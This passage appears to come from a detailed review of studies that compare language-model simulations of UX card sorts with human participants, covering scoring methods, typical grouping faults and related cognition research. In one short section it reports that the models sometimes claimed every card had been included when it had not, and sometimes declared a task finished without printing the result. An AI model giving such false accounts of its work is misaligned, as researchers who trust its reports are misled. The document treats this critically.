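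Contamination may also explain the match. Best Buy and its competitors publish their menus, and product pages across the web commonly show each item's department. GPT-4's training text very probably included a great deal of this, so ChatGPT may have been recalling how electronics shops arrange their goods instead of working out how shoppers would. One way to test this inference would be to score ChatGPT's groups against both Best Buy's menu and the shoppers' structure. If they were closer to the menu, recall would be the likelier explanation.

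Shoppers have seen those menus too, and someone who has learned from buying a television online that it belongs with soundbars may sort the cards that way. The people and the model could then agree because both learned from shops. This hardly matters for an electronics retailer, whose customers probably expect a conventional menu, but it does matter for an organisation whose content has no established arrangement, because the model would have had much less to learn from.

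Two years later, Lewis and Sauro reached a related view about surveys in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*. They mention a commercial simulation that closely reproduced a large survey of wealthy people, and a critic's objection that the underlying models had already been trained on the data. They think simulated answers are most promising where the real answers are already known and stable, in which case the model is "just an easier way to query your database". Consumer electronics may be close to that situation.

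### What practitioners made of it

Nielsen headed his account "AI Replicates Card Sorting Findings", but he did not think the study showed that teams could do without human participants. He suggested using a model for a first classification, then possibly checking it in a closed card sort with the target audience.

A closed sort is a weak check on this risk. It shows whether people can fit the cards into the model's categories, and people usually manage to put a card somewhere, but it cannot show that they would have made different categories themselves. An open sort can show this, and Adepegba (2026) recommends running one with 15 to 20 participants after the model's attempt.

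Adepegba also suggests running the prompt three or four times with small variations, and interprets cards that stay together as having strong natural associations and cards that move around as ambiguous and most in need of human testing. This is an easy way to choose which cards to look at first. However, variation between runs measures how consistent the model is, and a model can place a card the same way every time even when people disagree about it, so the stable cards still need testing with people.

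His explanation of the Best Buy result is harder to accept. He writes that people grouped the products by how they use them, whereas ChatGPT used the standard retail taxonomy. If that had happened often, the two sets of categories should have had noticeably different names, but both Nielsen and the researchers found the names very similar. Kuric and colleagues later found models and people taking different perspectives on the same cards, so the pattern does occur elsewhere, but the Best Buy study is weak evidence for it.

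Nielsen criticised the study for measuring whether ChatGPT and people put products in the same categories, when the purpose of a card sort is to inspire a structure in which people find things quickly. Sometimes the better menu puts an item where most participants did not, or uses a label that a professional writer thought of. He also regretted that most card sorts, including online ones with people, now ignore what participants say while sorting. A team can ask ChatGPT why it put a product in a category, but he considers models poor at explaining themselves, and the answer would not describe the customers' reasoning.

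His remaining complaint was that ChatGPT had been dealt "a bad hand" because it saw only product names. People need short cards to keep an overview, but a model could read every product's full description, and he guessed that this would improve its sorting. In a 2023 MeasuringU experiment with 623 participants, adding images to text cards usually left the results unchanged, except where the text was ambiguous or the image hard to recognise, which suggests that fuller descriptions would help only with certain cards. They would also give the model information that the participants never had, quite possibly including the shop's own terms for its departments. That may suit a team that only wants a good first draft of a menu, but it makes the model a poorer stand-in for the participants.

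### Nielsen's averaged mental model

Sauro, Schiavone and Lewis remarked in passing that one could regard a language model as a mental model itself, built from a vast body of human writing. Nielsen thought this profound and took it further. Because a model learns from the writing of millions of people, he argued, it becomes a kind of averaged brain, with an averaged view of how people think about things. Most people associate refrigerators with kitchens and a few with garages, so a model will give the kitchen as its main answer and can list the garage as an alternative. The model's first proposal should therefore roughly reflect the consensus, unlike a designer's own ideas, which reflect specialist knowledge.

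Some later evidence fits the idea of an averaged brain well. Kuric and colleagues found that models predicted the most prominent patterns in human sorts reasonably well but lacked realistic diversity, and that asking for one overall grouping could be more accurate than simulating individuals. Nielsen also suggested running ChatGPT 200 times and merging the results, as researchers do with 200 participants, and thought this would probably improve the match. That looks less promising if each run draws on the same average. Merging the runs would smooth out chance variation, such as the gap between 63% and 77%, but would not correct the placement of any product that the model consistently put in the wrong group.

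In MeasuringU's tree test, however, ChatGPT found pages far more reliably than typical participants did, so the firm compared it to an expert user. Simulated averages are also unreliable in surveys and psychology experiments. Lewis and Sauro reviewed 12 papers and counted four findings in which simulated averages or percentages matched human ones and seven in which they did not. In all three findings on the spread of answers, the simulated results did not match the human ones.

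The deeper difficulty is that a model averages what people write, and retailers, manufacturers and reviewers write far more about refrigerators than ordinary owners do. The two groups probably agree about Best Buy's products, which is why Nielsen limited his claim to common things, but they can disagree badly over an organisation's own vocabulary. Adepegba describes a card sort for a New York design museum in which visitors said they did not understand the labels "MAD Ball" and "Burke Prize", which staff used every day. A model that had read the museum's announcements might well recognise these as an event and an award and sort them accordingly, leaving the museum unaware that its visitors did not understand them.

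## Twenty-eight real card sorts repeated with four models

In *Card Sorting Simulator*, Kuric and colleagues used language models to repeat 28 open card sorts that other UX researchers had already run with people. The cards covered a much wider range than Best Buy's products, and this appears to be the largest published comparison of simulated and human card sorting. When they asked a model for one overall grouping, the result was recognisably similar to the human one, but about a third of the cards were placed differently. When they asked it to sort as each participant in turn, the groups were barely better than chance.

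### The card sorts

The researchers contacted selected UXtweak customers who had run an open card sort in 2024, and copied one randomly chosen study from each customer who agreed. They kept studies in English with at least 10 participants and at least 10 cards, and counted only the participants who had sorted every card.

The 28 card sorts had 1,399 participants in total. The median study had 34 cards and 34 participants, and the number of cards ranged from 10 to 87. Topics included network settings, healthcare, online shopping, education, finance and transport. Some studies recruited from narrow groups, such as American homeowners with high incomes for a study of expensive products, and experts in a specialised profession for another.

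UX practitioners wrote these cards for real decisions, so the sets include awkward labels that an experimenter might have cleaned up. The results were private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Weaker contamination is still possible, because some of the organisations probably had public websites, and a model could have learned how their menus were arranged.

About 92% of the participants were in North America or Europe, and only 32 were in Asia, Africa or South America. The scores therefore measure how well models predict the groupings of mostly Western people working in English.

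### Four prompts

Each prompt began by asking the model to imagine that it represented the study's participants. The raw-data prompt then asked for every participant's complete sort, in a table with one row for each card that each person sorted. It told the model to treat each participant as a separate person who might place a card differently from the others. The median study, with 34 participants and 34 cards, needed 1,156 rows.

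The matrix prompt asked only for the percentage of participants who would group each pair of cards. It limited the model to percentages that the sample could produce, so a study with four participants allowed only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

The grouping prompt asked for a single set of named groups, as if someone had already analysed all the sorts and chosen the best overall result. The last prompt was the same but left out the study's context (the participants' demographics, the welcome message and the instructions).

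GPT-4o received all four prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 received only the two that asked for a single grouping, because they had failed to produce usable raw data or matrices in early trials. All four models were the latest versions available in February 2025. The researchers ran each GPT-4o prompt four times per study to see how much the answers varied. They apparently ran each prompt for the other models once per study, since they reported a total of 616 prompts.

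If an answer left out a card or used one twice, the researchers ran the prompt again. This happened with about 17% of prompts, usually only once. The scores therefore cover only answers that passed this check, so someone who pasted the same prompt into a chatbot would sometimes get a worse answer.

### Turning the answers into comparable groups

For both the human and simulated results, the researchers built a similarity matrix, mapped it with multidimensional scaling and divided the map into groups with k-means.

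The researchers chose the number of groups with the elbow method. They tried several numbers and measured how far the cards were from the centres of their groups each time. More groups always bring the cards closer to a centre, but after a certain point the improvement becomes small. A graph of the distances bends at that point, and the researchers used the number of groups at the sharpest bend.

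The simulated raw data went through every step, as the human data did. Simulated matrices needed only the scaling and k-means, and simulated groupings needed neither. The researchers could then compare each simulated grouping with the human one.

The human grouping therefore depends partly on the algorithm. The participants made an average of 6.4 categories each, but the steps above produced a median of eight groups. A model that returned six broad groups, as a typical participant did, would usually have scored lower for being too general. Another standard method might have given a quite different number of groups, as Nawaz's analysis of student card sorts showed.

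### Scores for each prompt

The table shows GPT-4o's average scores over the 28 studies.

| What GPT-4o returned | NMI | ARI | Cards to move | Matrix correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every participant's sort | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19.0 | .10 |
| A similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 | 12.0 | .47 |
| One grouping | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11.3 | .43 |

The prompt for one grouping had the best ARI and needed the fewest moves to match the human result. In a study with 34 cards, 11.3 moves means that about two thirds of the cards matched, close to the 68% average in the Best Buy study. That is a decent first draft of a menu, but a designer would not know which third of the cards to move.

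The matrix prompt did nearly as well as the grouping prompt, and its matrix correlation was slightly higher. The correlation comparison slightly favours the matrix prompt, however, because the researchers had to fill the grouping prompt's matrix with only 0% and 100%. The matrix prompt also produces much longer answers, so they recommend asking for the grouping.

The raw-data prompt did far worse, though how much worse depends on the score. Its ARI of 0.10 is close to chance. The NMI of 0.50 looks better because NMI is not corrected for chance. In a typical study, two random sorts of 34 cards into eight nearly equal groups would have an average NMI of about 0.41. This is an estimate, not a reported figure. A common approximation gives 0.35, which is too low for a set this small.

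The raw data also produced more groups than the human data, with a median of ten instead of eight, which raises the chance level further. If 34 cards are sorted randomly into ten groups and again into eight, the estimated NMI between the two sorts is about 0.46. The simulated participants' NMI of 0.50 is hardly better, so the ARI gives a more accurate impression.

The same correction also makes the best result less impressive. If chance gives an NMI of 0.41, then 0.68 is about 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, close to the ARI of 0.42.

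Repeating the prompts changed the single groupings little. The ARI for the same study typically varied by about 0.05 between runs, and the number of cards to move by about one. For the raw data, the ARI varied by about 0.15, which is more than the average ARI of 0.10. Kuric and colleagues call the variation negligible for all the prompts, but that is hard to accept for the raw data.

### Why simulating each participant did worst

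Simulating individual card sorts and then combining them was less accurate than predicting the combined result directly, even though combining individual sorts is how researchers find the common structure in real data. Kuric and colleagues describe this as a paradox, although they had predicted it, reasoning that simulating individual people is a more complex task than predicting a summary.

The raw data failed in two ways. In five of the 28 studies, GPT-4o gave every simulated participant the same sort. In many of the others, the sorts differed seemingly at random, with no clear structure when the researchers added them up. Real participants partly agree, and their differences tend to follow a pattern. Most of the council's residents might put parking permits with road repairs, while someone who sorts pages by urgency might not, and would probably sort the other cards by urgency too.

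To simulate a sample well, a model has to get the most common grouping right, and also who departs from it, how often and in which direction. To produce a single grouping, it only has to get the most common one right. To produce a matrix, it has to get the percentages right but doesn't have to simulate consistent individuals. GPT-4o's matrices showed the strongest groups reasonably well, but the middling percentages, where people partly agree, were mostly noise. K-means could still find the strong groups, which is why such a noisy matrix scored almost as well as the single grouping.

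The length of the answers might also have lowered the scores, because models make more mistakes in long tables, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a study with 34 cards and 34 participants, the matrix has 1,156 cells and the raw data has 1,156 rows, yet the matrix scored much better. The rows contain more text, so length may still have had some effect.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in opinion surveys. Models described the spread of people's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it by giving one answer at a time, which the paper calls the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

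In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by comparing three chat models with the base models they came from. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers train it further to make it a helpful assistant. The researchers used 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. In one test, a model played many respondents separately, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option.

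The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. Assuming that people choose each option equally often gives an error of 27%. The chat models did worse than this when they answered as individuals, with errors of 37% to 46%. When they estimated the percentage of people choosing each option, their errors were 19% to 29%. The base models were better than the chat models at answering as individuals, with errors of 25% to 27%, because their answers were more varied.

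Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model plays an assistant who is playing a respondent, so every respondent sounds like the assistant. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the extra training just makes a model's output less varied. Either would help explain the card sorts, because all four models in that study were chat models. The studies aren't an exact match, though, because GPT-4o wrote all its card-sorting participants in one answer, whereas the survey models answered separately for each respondent.

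Using a separate prompt for each participant would probably not fix the card-sorting simulation. When Kuric and colleagues later simulated first-click tests that way, nearly all the simulated people clicked the same thing, and the results were further from the human ones than when one prompt covered the whole sample.

So the models seem to have learned a good deal about which topics people usually associate and much less about how people differ. But a model could produce a grouping similar to people's by classifying the cards sensibly, without considering the participants. The prompt without context doesn't test this, because it still told the model that it represented the participants. A prompt that only asked the model to group the cards would have been a useful comparison.

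The two kinds of answer can differ on opinion questions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) used six models and three datasets to compare what models said a group thinks with the answers they were most likely to give when speaking for that group. The most common answer differed between the two on a large share of the questions. A model that estimates a population's views well therefore may not act like a member of that population.

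### The four models compared

All four models did about equally well when they returned one grouping.

| Model | NMI | ARI | Cards to move | Matrix correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.48 | 10.7 | .50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.72 | 0.46 | 10.4 | .48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11.3 | .43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 11.6 | .42 |

Claude did best on three of the measures, but its advantage was statistically significant only against DeepSeek, and only for NMI and the matrix correlation. When the researchers removed the context from the prompts, the models did not differ significantly.

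Accuracy depended far more on the cards than on the model. The best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in average ARI, but each model's ARI had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between studies. NMI ranged from a perfect 1 for some small, simple sets to 0.42 for one with 55 difficult cards. A team could therefore predict little about the accuracy of its own simulation from which of these models it used.

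Developers train models on much of the same text, so different models may agree and still be wrong about what people do. A team that gets the same grouping from Claude and GPT-4o should not treat the second result as an independent check.

### Adding context made no measurable difference

Describing the participants and the study in the prompt did not improve the simulation. GPT-4o had an average NMI of 0.68 and an ARI of 0.42 with this context, and 0.69 and 0.42 without it. Kuric and colleagues had expected context to help, since a 25-year-old student and a 60-year-old accountant would be expected to sort financial terms differently. They also looked for individual studies where context had clearly helped and found none.

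There was little context, however. Only eight studies had any demographic information, because the other 20 had not specified who could take part. Twenty-two had their own welcome message, which might describe the topic or the purpose of the study. Nine had their own instructions, which were mostly about how to move the cards, though some asked people not to sort in a particular way.

The researchers separately tested the eight studies with demographics and again found no significant difference. With so few studies, the test could have detected only a large and consistent improvement. The scores also don't show whether the models ignored the demographics or reacted to them in ways that real participants would not.

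This is a fair test of the information a card-sorting tool already has, which is what the researchers wanted to know for their own tool. Detailed personas, based for example on interviews with a bank's customers, might still help. Kuric and colleagues mention writing a persona for each participant and combining many separate answers, but they think recruiting people might be more efficient given the extra work. They also warn that the researcher's biases could influence the personas.

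### Larger sets and harder labels

The scores fell as the card sorts became more complex. The researchers divided the 28 studies into three groups by number of cards, then divided them again by how abstract the labels were and how much specialist knowledge they required. The table shows the average NMI when the models returned one grouping.

| Number of cards | NMI | Difficulty of labels | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
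| 26 or fewer | 0.77 | Simple | 0.78 |
| 27 to 45 | 0.70 | Moderate | 0.68 |
| 46 or more | 0.65 | Complex | 0.64 |

This fits common sense, because a model has more chances to go wrong with more cards and has probably seen less discussion of the terms on the difficult ones. But NMI is a poor score for comparing sets of different sizes, because chance alone produces higher scores on small sets. The ARI would avoid most of this problem. Kuric and colleagues calculated it for every study but report the effects of complexity only in NMI.

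How much this matters depends on the number of groups in each set, which the paper also doesn't report by set size. As a rough estimate, if both the human and the simulated results had eight equal groups in every study, and typical small, medium and large sets had 24, 34 and 56 cards, the chance levels would be about 0.53, 0.41 and 0.26. If larger sets instead had more groups, for instance five groups for 20 cards, eight for 34 and ten for 60, the chance levels would be roughly 0.33, 0.41 and 0.34.

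| Number of cards | Reported NMI | Corrected, always eight groups | Corrected, more groups in larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 27 to 45 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 46 or more | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The corrected figures place each score on a scale from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). If every study had eight groups, the effect of the number of cards disappears. If larger sets had more groups, small sets really were easier, but medium and large sets were about equally hard. The second assumption seems more realistic, since few people would make eight groups from 20 cards. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the decline from 0.70 to 0.65.

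The statistical tests also make the effects look more certain than they are. The researchers report p-values below .001 from 112 scores, but these are four scores for each of 28 studies, and they are not independent because a card set that is hard for one run or model is usually hard for others. If the four scores were identical, counting each study once would give a p-value of about .10 for the number of cards and .04 for label difficulty. The real scores differ somewhat, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the evidence is stronger for an effect of label difficulty than for an effect of the number of cards.

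The effects of card-set size and label difficulty are hard to separate because a study can have both many cards and difficult labels. The researchers' worst example had 55 cards and difficult labels, while the studies with perfect scores were generally small and simple. The researchers tested each factor separately, so some of the apparent effect of difficult labels may come from larger card sets, or vice versa.

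Inconsistent human sorting may also explain part of the effect of difficult labels. People sorted banking terms less consistently than electrical goods, so a model would score lower on the banking terms even if it predicted the average customer equally well.

### No human ceiling

The paper doesn't report how well two human samples would have agreed on the same cards, although the researchers could have calculated a split-half ceiling from their data. Each half would have had only 17 people in the median study, but that is enough for a rough estimate.

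Without that, the closest comparison is the human-only experiment by Kuric and colleagues, though it used different cards. Two small human groups in that experiment reached a correlation of .68 on the banking terms and .91 on the electrical goods. In the simulation, GPT-4o's matrices had an average correlation of .47 with the human ones. The median study in the simulation had more participants than those small groups, so two human groups of its size would probably have agreed even more closely. By this measure, a simulated matrix can't replace a second sample of people.

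The gap may be smaller for the final groups. The simulation's NMI of 0.68 is about 0.46 after the rough correction for chance, close to the AMI of 0.49 between people who sorted all the banking terms and people who sorted a subset. But sorting different numbers of cards lowers people's agreement, so two samples who sorted the same cards would probably agree more. A model could also be near the ceiling for some difficult card sets and far below it for easy ones. An average over 28 studies would not show this.

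### Whose results these are

UXtweak supplied the card sorts and some of the funding, and two Slovak public funding bodies supplied the rest of the funding. The researchers declare no competing interests. They conclude that models are accurate enough for quick preliminary feedback but not for replacing participants. Their scores support this conclusion reasonably well, but it also suits UXtweak, which recruits participants and could add a simulator to its card-sorting tool. That makes independent results more valuable.

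Nobody else can easily check the scores because the customers' card labels and sorts are private, though the researchers say they may share some anonymised data on request. They published the prompts, so another team could try them on its own past card sorts. They refined the prompts on several studies and models, mainly to prevent mistakes such as missing cards. If any of those studies were among the 28, the scores may be slightly better than they would be for new card sets.

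No one seems to have published a repeat of the 28 sorts with models from 2026, so the scores describe GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 as they were in early 2025. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether newer models would do better. In the first-click tests, Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 spread its simulated clicks over more options than GPT-4.1 but did not match people's clicks significantly better. In the survey research by Grief-Albert and colleagues, larger models were generally better at estimating a population's answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with an error of 14%. The grouping prompt is closer to the survey task, so it may well work better now than it did in 2025.

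## How simulated groupings differ from human ones

When a model returned one grouping for a whole sample, it placed about a third of the cards differently from people. Kuric and colleagues inspected the groupings and found several recurring faults, but they give a count for only one kind of faulty grouping, so we don't know how common the others are. Their card sets are private, so most of the examples here come from the bank's eight pages.

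### Groups built on one shared feature

Some simulated groups were too narrow, mostly when a card set included a few cards with an obvious logical link. The model put those cards in a group of their own, while participants combined them with other cards based on how they would use them or on a more abstract idea.

The bank's model made this mistake when it grouped "Lost card", "Card PIN", "Card limits" and "Card travel insurance". All four pages concern cards, but customers put "Lost card" with fraud because they want to stop a thief from spending their money, and they think of travel insurance when they book a trip.

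This fault lowers the adjusted Rand index (ARI) sharply, because all five pairs that the model wrongly joined are in that one group. When a low ARI comes with a short edit distance, it is worth checking whether one group contains most of the wrong pairs.

Before human sorts are available for comparison, a researcher can look for any group whose name repeats a word from most of its labels, then ask whether anyone would need all of those pages on the same occasion.

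People also group cards by their wording. The *Card sorting guide* from Lyssna, which sells user research software, repeats Jakob Nielsen's advice to avoid using the same words across cards. Most participants will put "Strawberry planting" with "Strawberry growing", and are likely to put "Planting strawberries" with "Planting wheat". Real customers might therefore have made the "card" group too, and a model that made it would then score well for matching a group based on the labels' wording rather than their meaning.

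This gives simulated sorts a modest use before a study starts. Kuric and colleagues suggest that a model's quick, superficial sorting may reveal shortcuts that participants could take when researchers want them to think harder. If a model makes a "card" group, for example, the bank could reword the labels.

### Groups that are too broad

The simulation also made the opposite mistake, combining cards that participants had separated. In a study about finance, it put a large share of the cards in a category called "Financial operations", while participants divided the same cards among several smaller categories. Kuric and colleagues think the smaller categories reflected people's understanding of the operations, their past experience and perhaps their use of similar systems. In another case, a simulated "Sales & marketing" category contained commercial materials that participants had grouped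 by theme.

These two examples look alike but need different repairs. If "Financial operations" only merged several human groups, a designer can split it. "Sales & marketing" contains cards that people expected to find in other groups, so a designer would have to return each card to its theme. The bank's "card" group has the same problem on a smaller scale.

The two kinds of fault affect the scores differently. Suppose another model merged the bank's emergency pages with the PIN and limits pages as "Everyday banking" but kept the three insurance pages together, as the customers did.

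| Model's fault | Cards to move | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the four "card" pages together | 2 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Merges emergencies with PIN and limits | 2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

As in the invented Best Buy example, merging whole groups lowers the score less than scattering cards does, because every pair of cards that customers grouped together stays together. But a menu with a single huge category would be hard to use.

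Group sizes are a better check for overly broad or overly narrow groups than the number of groups. The count would not reveal either fault, because the two could cancel out within the same result, and the single groupings had a median of eight groups, the same as the human results. In a typical study of 34 cards and eight groups, the average group has about four cards, so a category with 15 is worth checking.

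Kuric and colleagues did not test closed sorts, but they think a model might do better if given ready-made categories as a template. They also warn that models and people might interpret the same category differently.

### Groups that few people made

The single groupings sometimes contained what Kuric and colleagues call phantom groupings, which were much less prominent in the human results. Individual cards could also end up in categories that few participants had chosen. Neither problem is visible in the output, because a finished grouping shows every category as equally certain.

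Scores that compare finished groupings can't distinguish a pairing that nobody made from one that a minority made. If 45% of customers put two cards together but the final human grouping separated them, a model that put them together loses as much as if no customer had. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can use the human similarity matrix to find the percentage of people who joined each pair of cards in a simulated group, then average those percentages.

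Suppose 80% of the bank's customers grouped the PIN and limits pages together, and 30%, 25%, 15%, 15% and 5% did so for the other five pairs of pages in the model's "card" group. The average is 28%, so the group as a whole has little support, but the PIN and limits pages are worth keeping together. If the figures for the three pairs of insurance pages were 85%, 75% and 65%, that group would average 75%.

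This check needs human sorts, but a handful may be enough if the subject is as familiar as electrical goods.

### Disagreement that goes missing

When customers are split between two groups for a card such as travel insurance, a menu can link to the page from both. Designers could not use GPT-4o's similarity matrices to find such cards, because most of their mid-range percentages were noise.

A matrix correlation can hide the problem because the strongest pairs contribute most to it. Comparing only the pairs that, say, 20% to 60% of people joined would reveal more. A researcher without human data could run the prompt several times and check whether the middling values stay the same. If they change at random, they contain no information, though stable values could still be wrong.

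There is also a logical test. When everyone sorts all the cards, some combinations of percentages are impossible. For any cards A, B and C:

A with C ≥ (A with B) + (B with C) − 100%

If 90% of people put card A with card B and 80% put B with C, then at least 70% must have put all three together, and therefore A with C. Percentages from real sorts always follow this rule, but a model that writes percentages directly into a matrix may break it.

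People can break this rule too. The matrix prompt in the 28-study comparison included an invented example in which 95% of participants paired a cat with a dog and 75% paired the dog with a bird. At least 70% must then have paired the cat with the bird, but the example gives 65%. We can't tell whether this affected GPT-4o's answers. Checking for this error can rule out matrices that no real sample could produce, but it can't confirm that the remaining ones are accurate.

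The individual sorts that GPT-4o wrote did not reproduce human disagreement either. In five studies they were identical, and in many others they looked random. Identical sorts are easy to spot because they produce a matrix that contains only 0% and 100%. They are fairly harmless if the researcher notices, since the single grouping can still be used as a draft, but a researcher who misses the problem could report that all 34 participants agreed.

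If 34 people each dealt 34 cards at random into eight groups of similar size, the average pair of cards would be grouped together by about 10% of them, and nearly all pairs would fall between 0% and 20%. Similarity matrices from real participants usually have some pairs far above 20%, so a simulated matrix with no high values is probably noise.

Comparing simulated participants with each other can show whether their groupings vary too little or too much. In Nawaz's study, pairs of students differed by an average of 14 cards out of 37. Simulated participants that don't differ at all are copies, and a difference much greater than people's suggests noise. Even if they differ by as much as the students did, they may not disagree about the same cards as people.

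### Names that participants did not use

In an open sort, people who group a card in much the same way may give its category many different names. The simulated results lacked this variety. Kuric and colleagues also found that the models produced more general titles, which participants had often not used.

In the Best Buy study, ChatGPT's category names resembled the names for the human groupings, but researchers rather than participants had written those names. Models may be better at writing like a UX professional than at predicting the words a shopper would use.

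Part of the difference comes from the prompts. A model that returns one grouping can give each category only one name, even if human participants used many. The prompt for individual sorts is the fairer test of variety because the model had to give names for every simulated participant. Outside card sorting, *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) also found that three models' responses covered a narrower semantic range than people's.

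The agreement scores ignore group names, so a team has to check the names separately. The simplest way is to list the names that a few real participants use and count how many also appear in the simulation. If the bank's model produces "Account security services" where customers write "Help!" and "Something's wrong", the team needs to test that label.

### Missing cards and false assurances

The models also made mistakes in copying and counting. The most common was leaving out cards, which all four models did, especially in large sets. The next most common was changing the labels by correcting grammar, removing punctuation or making names more consistent, although the prompt had told the models to keep every card exactly as written.

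Other errors affected only some models:

- GPT-4o sometimes used a card twice, returned a matrix in which the two halves did not match, or declared the task finished without printing the result.
- DeepSeek sometimes put nearly every card in a category of its own, or all the cards in a single category.
- GPT-4o and DeepSeek sometimes got stuck in a long loop while trying to add missing cards.

No model invented a new card.

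The prompts included an instruction to check that every card appeared exactly once. The answers often ended with a statement such as "All X cards were included with no duplicates or omissions", but this was sometimes false, so a researcher can't rely on it. In other answers, the model identified a mistake and started again, up to six times in one reply.

Kuric and colleagues first asked the models to repair their answers step by step, but the repairs caused new problems. For example, a model might restore a missing card by putting it alone in a new category. The answer would then pass a simple count of the cards but include a category created only by the repair. Rerunning the original prompt worked better, and they did this for about 17% of prompts. They also corrected some formatting and card names by hand.

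A short script can catch most of these errors by checking that each original card appears once, that no cards have been added, and that at least two categories contain cards. For a matrix, it should also check that the two halves match. Exact text matching will flag a card with a changed apostrophe as both missing and new, so someone should look at the flagged labels before discarding the answer.

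These mistakes are the most likely of the faults to have become rarer since early 2025, because newer models can run such a script themselves. Fewer mistakes would make the output easier to use but would not make a "card" group any closer to what customers expect.

### Explanations tested on card sorts

In the 28-study comparison, scores for single groupings changed little between runs, between models or when the prompt described the study, so none of these can explain most of the disagreement. Agreement was lower when the labels were harder.

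However, these tests measured overall agreement. The researchers did not count narrow or phantom groups under each condition, so the tests can't show what causes a particular fault. Perhaps context made some groups less narrow and others too broad, leaving average agreement unchanged.

### Sorting from labels instead of experience

Kuric and colleagues explain the differences by noting that participants remember using similar products and services, while a model relies on associations learned from text. They compare a simulated sort to one by an expert, who may also see the subject differently from its users, though the model has no actual expertise. This explanation fits the "card" group well, but they did not test it on card sorts, and the evidence for it comes from other tasks.

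In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. Some scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, and others measured how strongly people experience the thing a word names through a sense, such as smell, or a part of the body, such as the hands.

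The researchers tested whether each model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. They found no evidence that the model's match was worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, compared with 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest to vision. The two models differ in other ways too, so images may not be the only reason.

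This evidence would matter more for a card sort of kitchen tools than for one of bank pages, because people can't smell or handle something like an insurance claim. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, studied abstract words, which are closer to the bank's labels. They asked 21 models to list four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, repeating an earlier study of human participants. They then sorted the answers into four types: physical experience, feelings and inner states, social content and verbal associations.

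The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer associations about feelings and inner states. The researchers also compared how often each word prompted each type of answer in models and in people. The best model's correlation with people was about .38, against an estimated human ceiling of .97. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were .37 and .92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

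The models did much better when the researchers named the quality and asked for a rating, for example of how strongly a word relates to emotion. The best model's ratings then correlated .76 with people's, compared with a ceiling of about .87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings but only 32% for free listing. The models seem to encode much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless prompted to.

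An open card sort resembles the listing task, because nobody tells participants which quality to sort by. A model might therefore rate "Lost card" as very urgent and still not group the pages by urgency. If so, it might help to ask the model when a customer would need each page before asking it to group them. The 28-study comparison did not test this.

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) found that free associations between words and category relations formed distinct networks in people, but could be merged with little loss in models. "Lost card" may make a customer think of panic and a phone call, even though it belongs to the category of card services. If a model's associations mostly follow the category, it may be less likely to group the page with fraud.

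Training models on completed card sorts might correct some of these differences. Kuric and colleagues suggest this as a way to teach models realistic variety and how general people's categories are. They caution that the models could also pick up biases from the subject matter and participants of those studies.

### A pull towards tidy categories

Another explanation is that models treat categories as more uniform and more separate than people do. The clearest evidence comes from a study of emotions, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since updated to include models from 2026). In it, 72 Americans and eight models rated 270 everyday situations, each linked to one of 15 emotions, on 17 scales such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took.

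Compared with people, the models gave more similar ratings to situations involving the same emotion and more different ratings to situations involving different emotions. A simple classifier predicting the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people, where 1 is perfect. The human averages are noisy because they come from about four people per situation, but the researchers report that their results held up when they allowed for this.

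Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities left the pattern almost unchanged. Personality descriptions loosened the categories, but the descriptions that loosened them most also made the ratings less like people's. Adding what was known about participants did not help in the card sorts either.

If models treat web pages in the same way, they would classify travel insurance as clearly a card service or clearly insurance, while customers see it as a bit of both. That would explain the lack of mid-range percentages better than a reliance on labels does, but it would not predict whether the categories would be too broad or too narrow.

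*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) clustered the numerical representations of 1,049 items inside more than 40 models. It compared the clusters with 34 ordinary categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. The clusters matched the human categories well above chance, with an adjusted mutual information of about 0.55. But the models poorly captured how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and for most models the correlation with such judgements was below .2.

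Typicality matters in a card sort because the cards that cause trouble are usually poor examples of their category. "Card travel insurance", for example, is a less obvious insurance page than "Home insurance". A model that doesn't capture this difference will place both cards with equal confidence.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts into compact clusters, whereas people keep looser categories that preserve more meaning. This is weaker evidence that models sort tidily, because the study measured compactness as distance in the models' own representations and used a clustering method that keeps this distance small. Human categories were almost bound to look looser. Psychologists had also chosen the human categories themselves, so the comparison can't show whether a model would reproduce groups that people make freely, such as "things I need in an emergency".

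### What the prompt asked for

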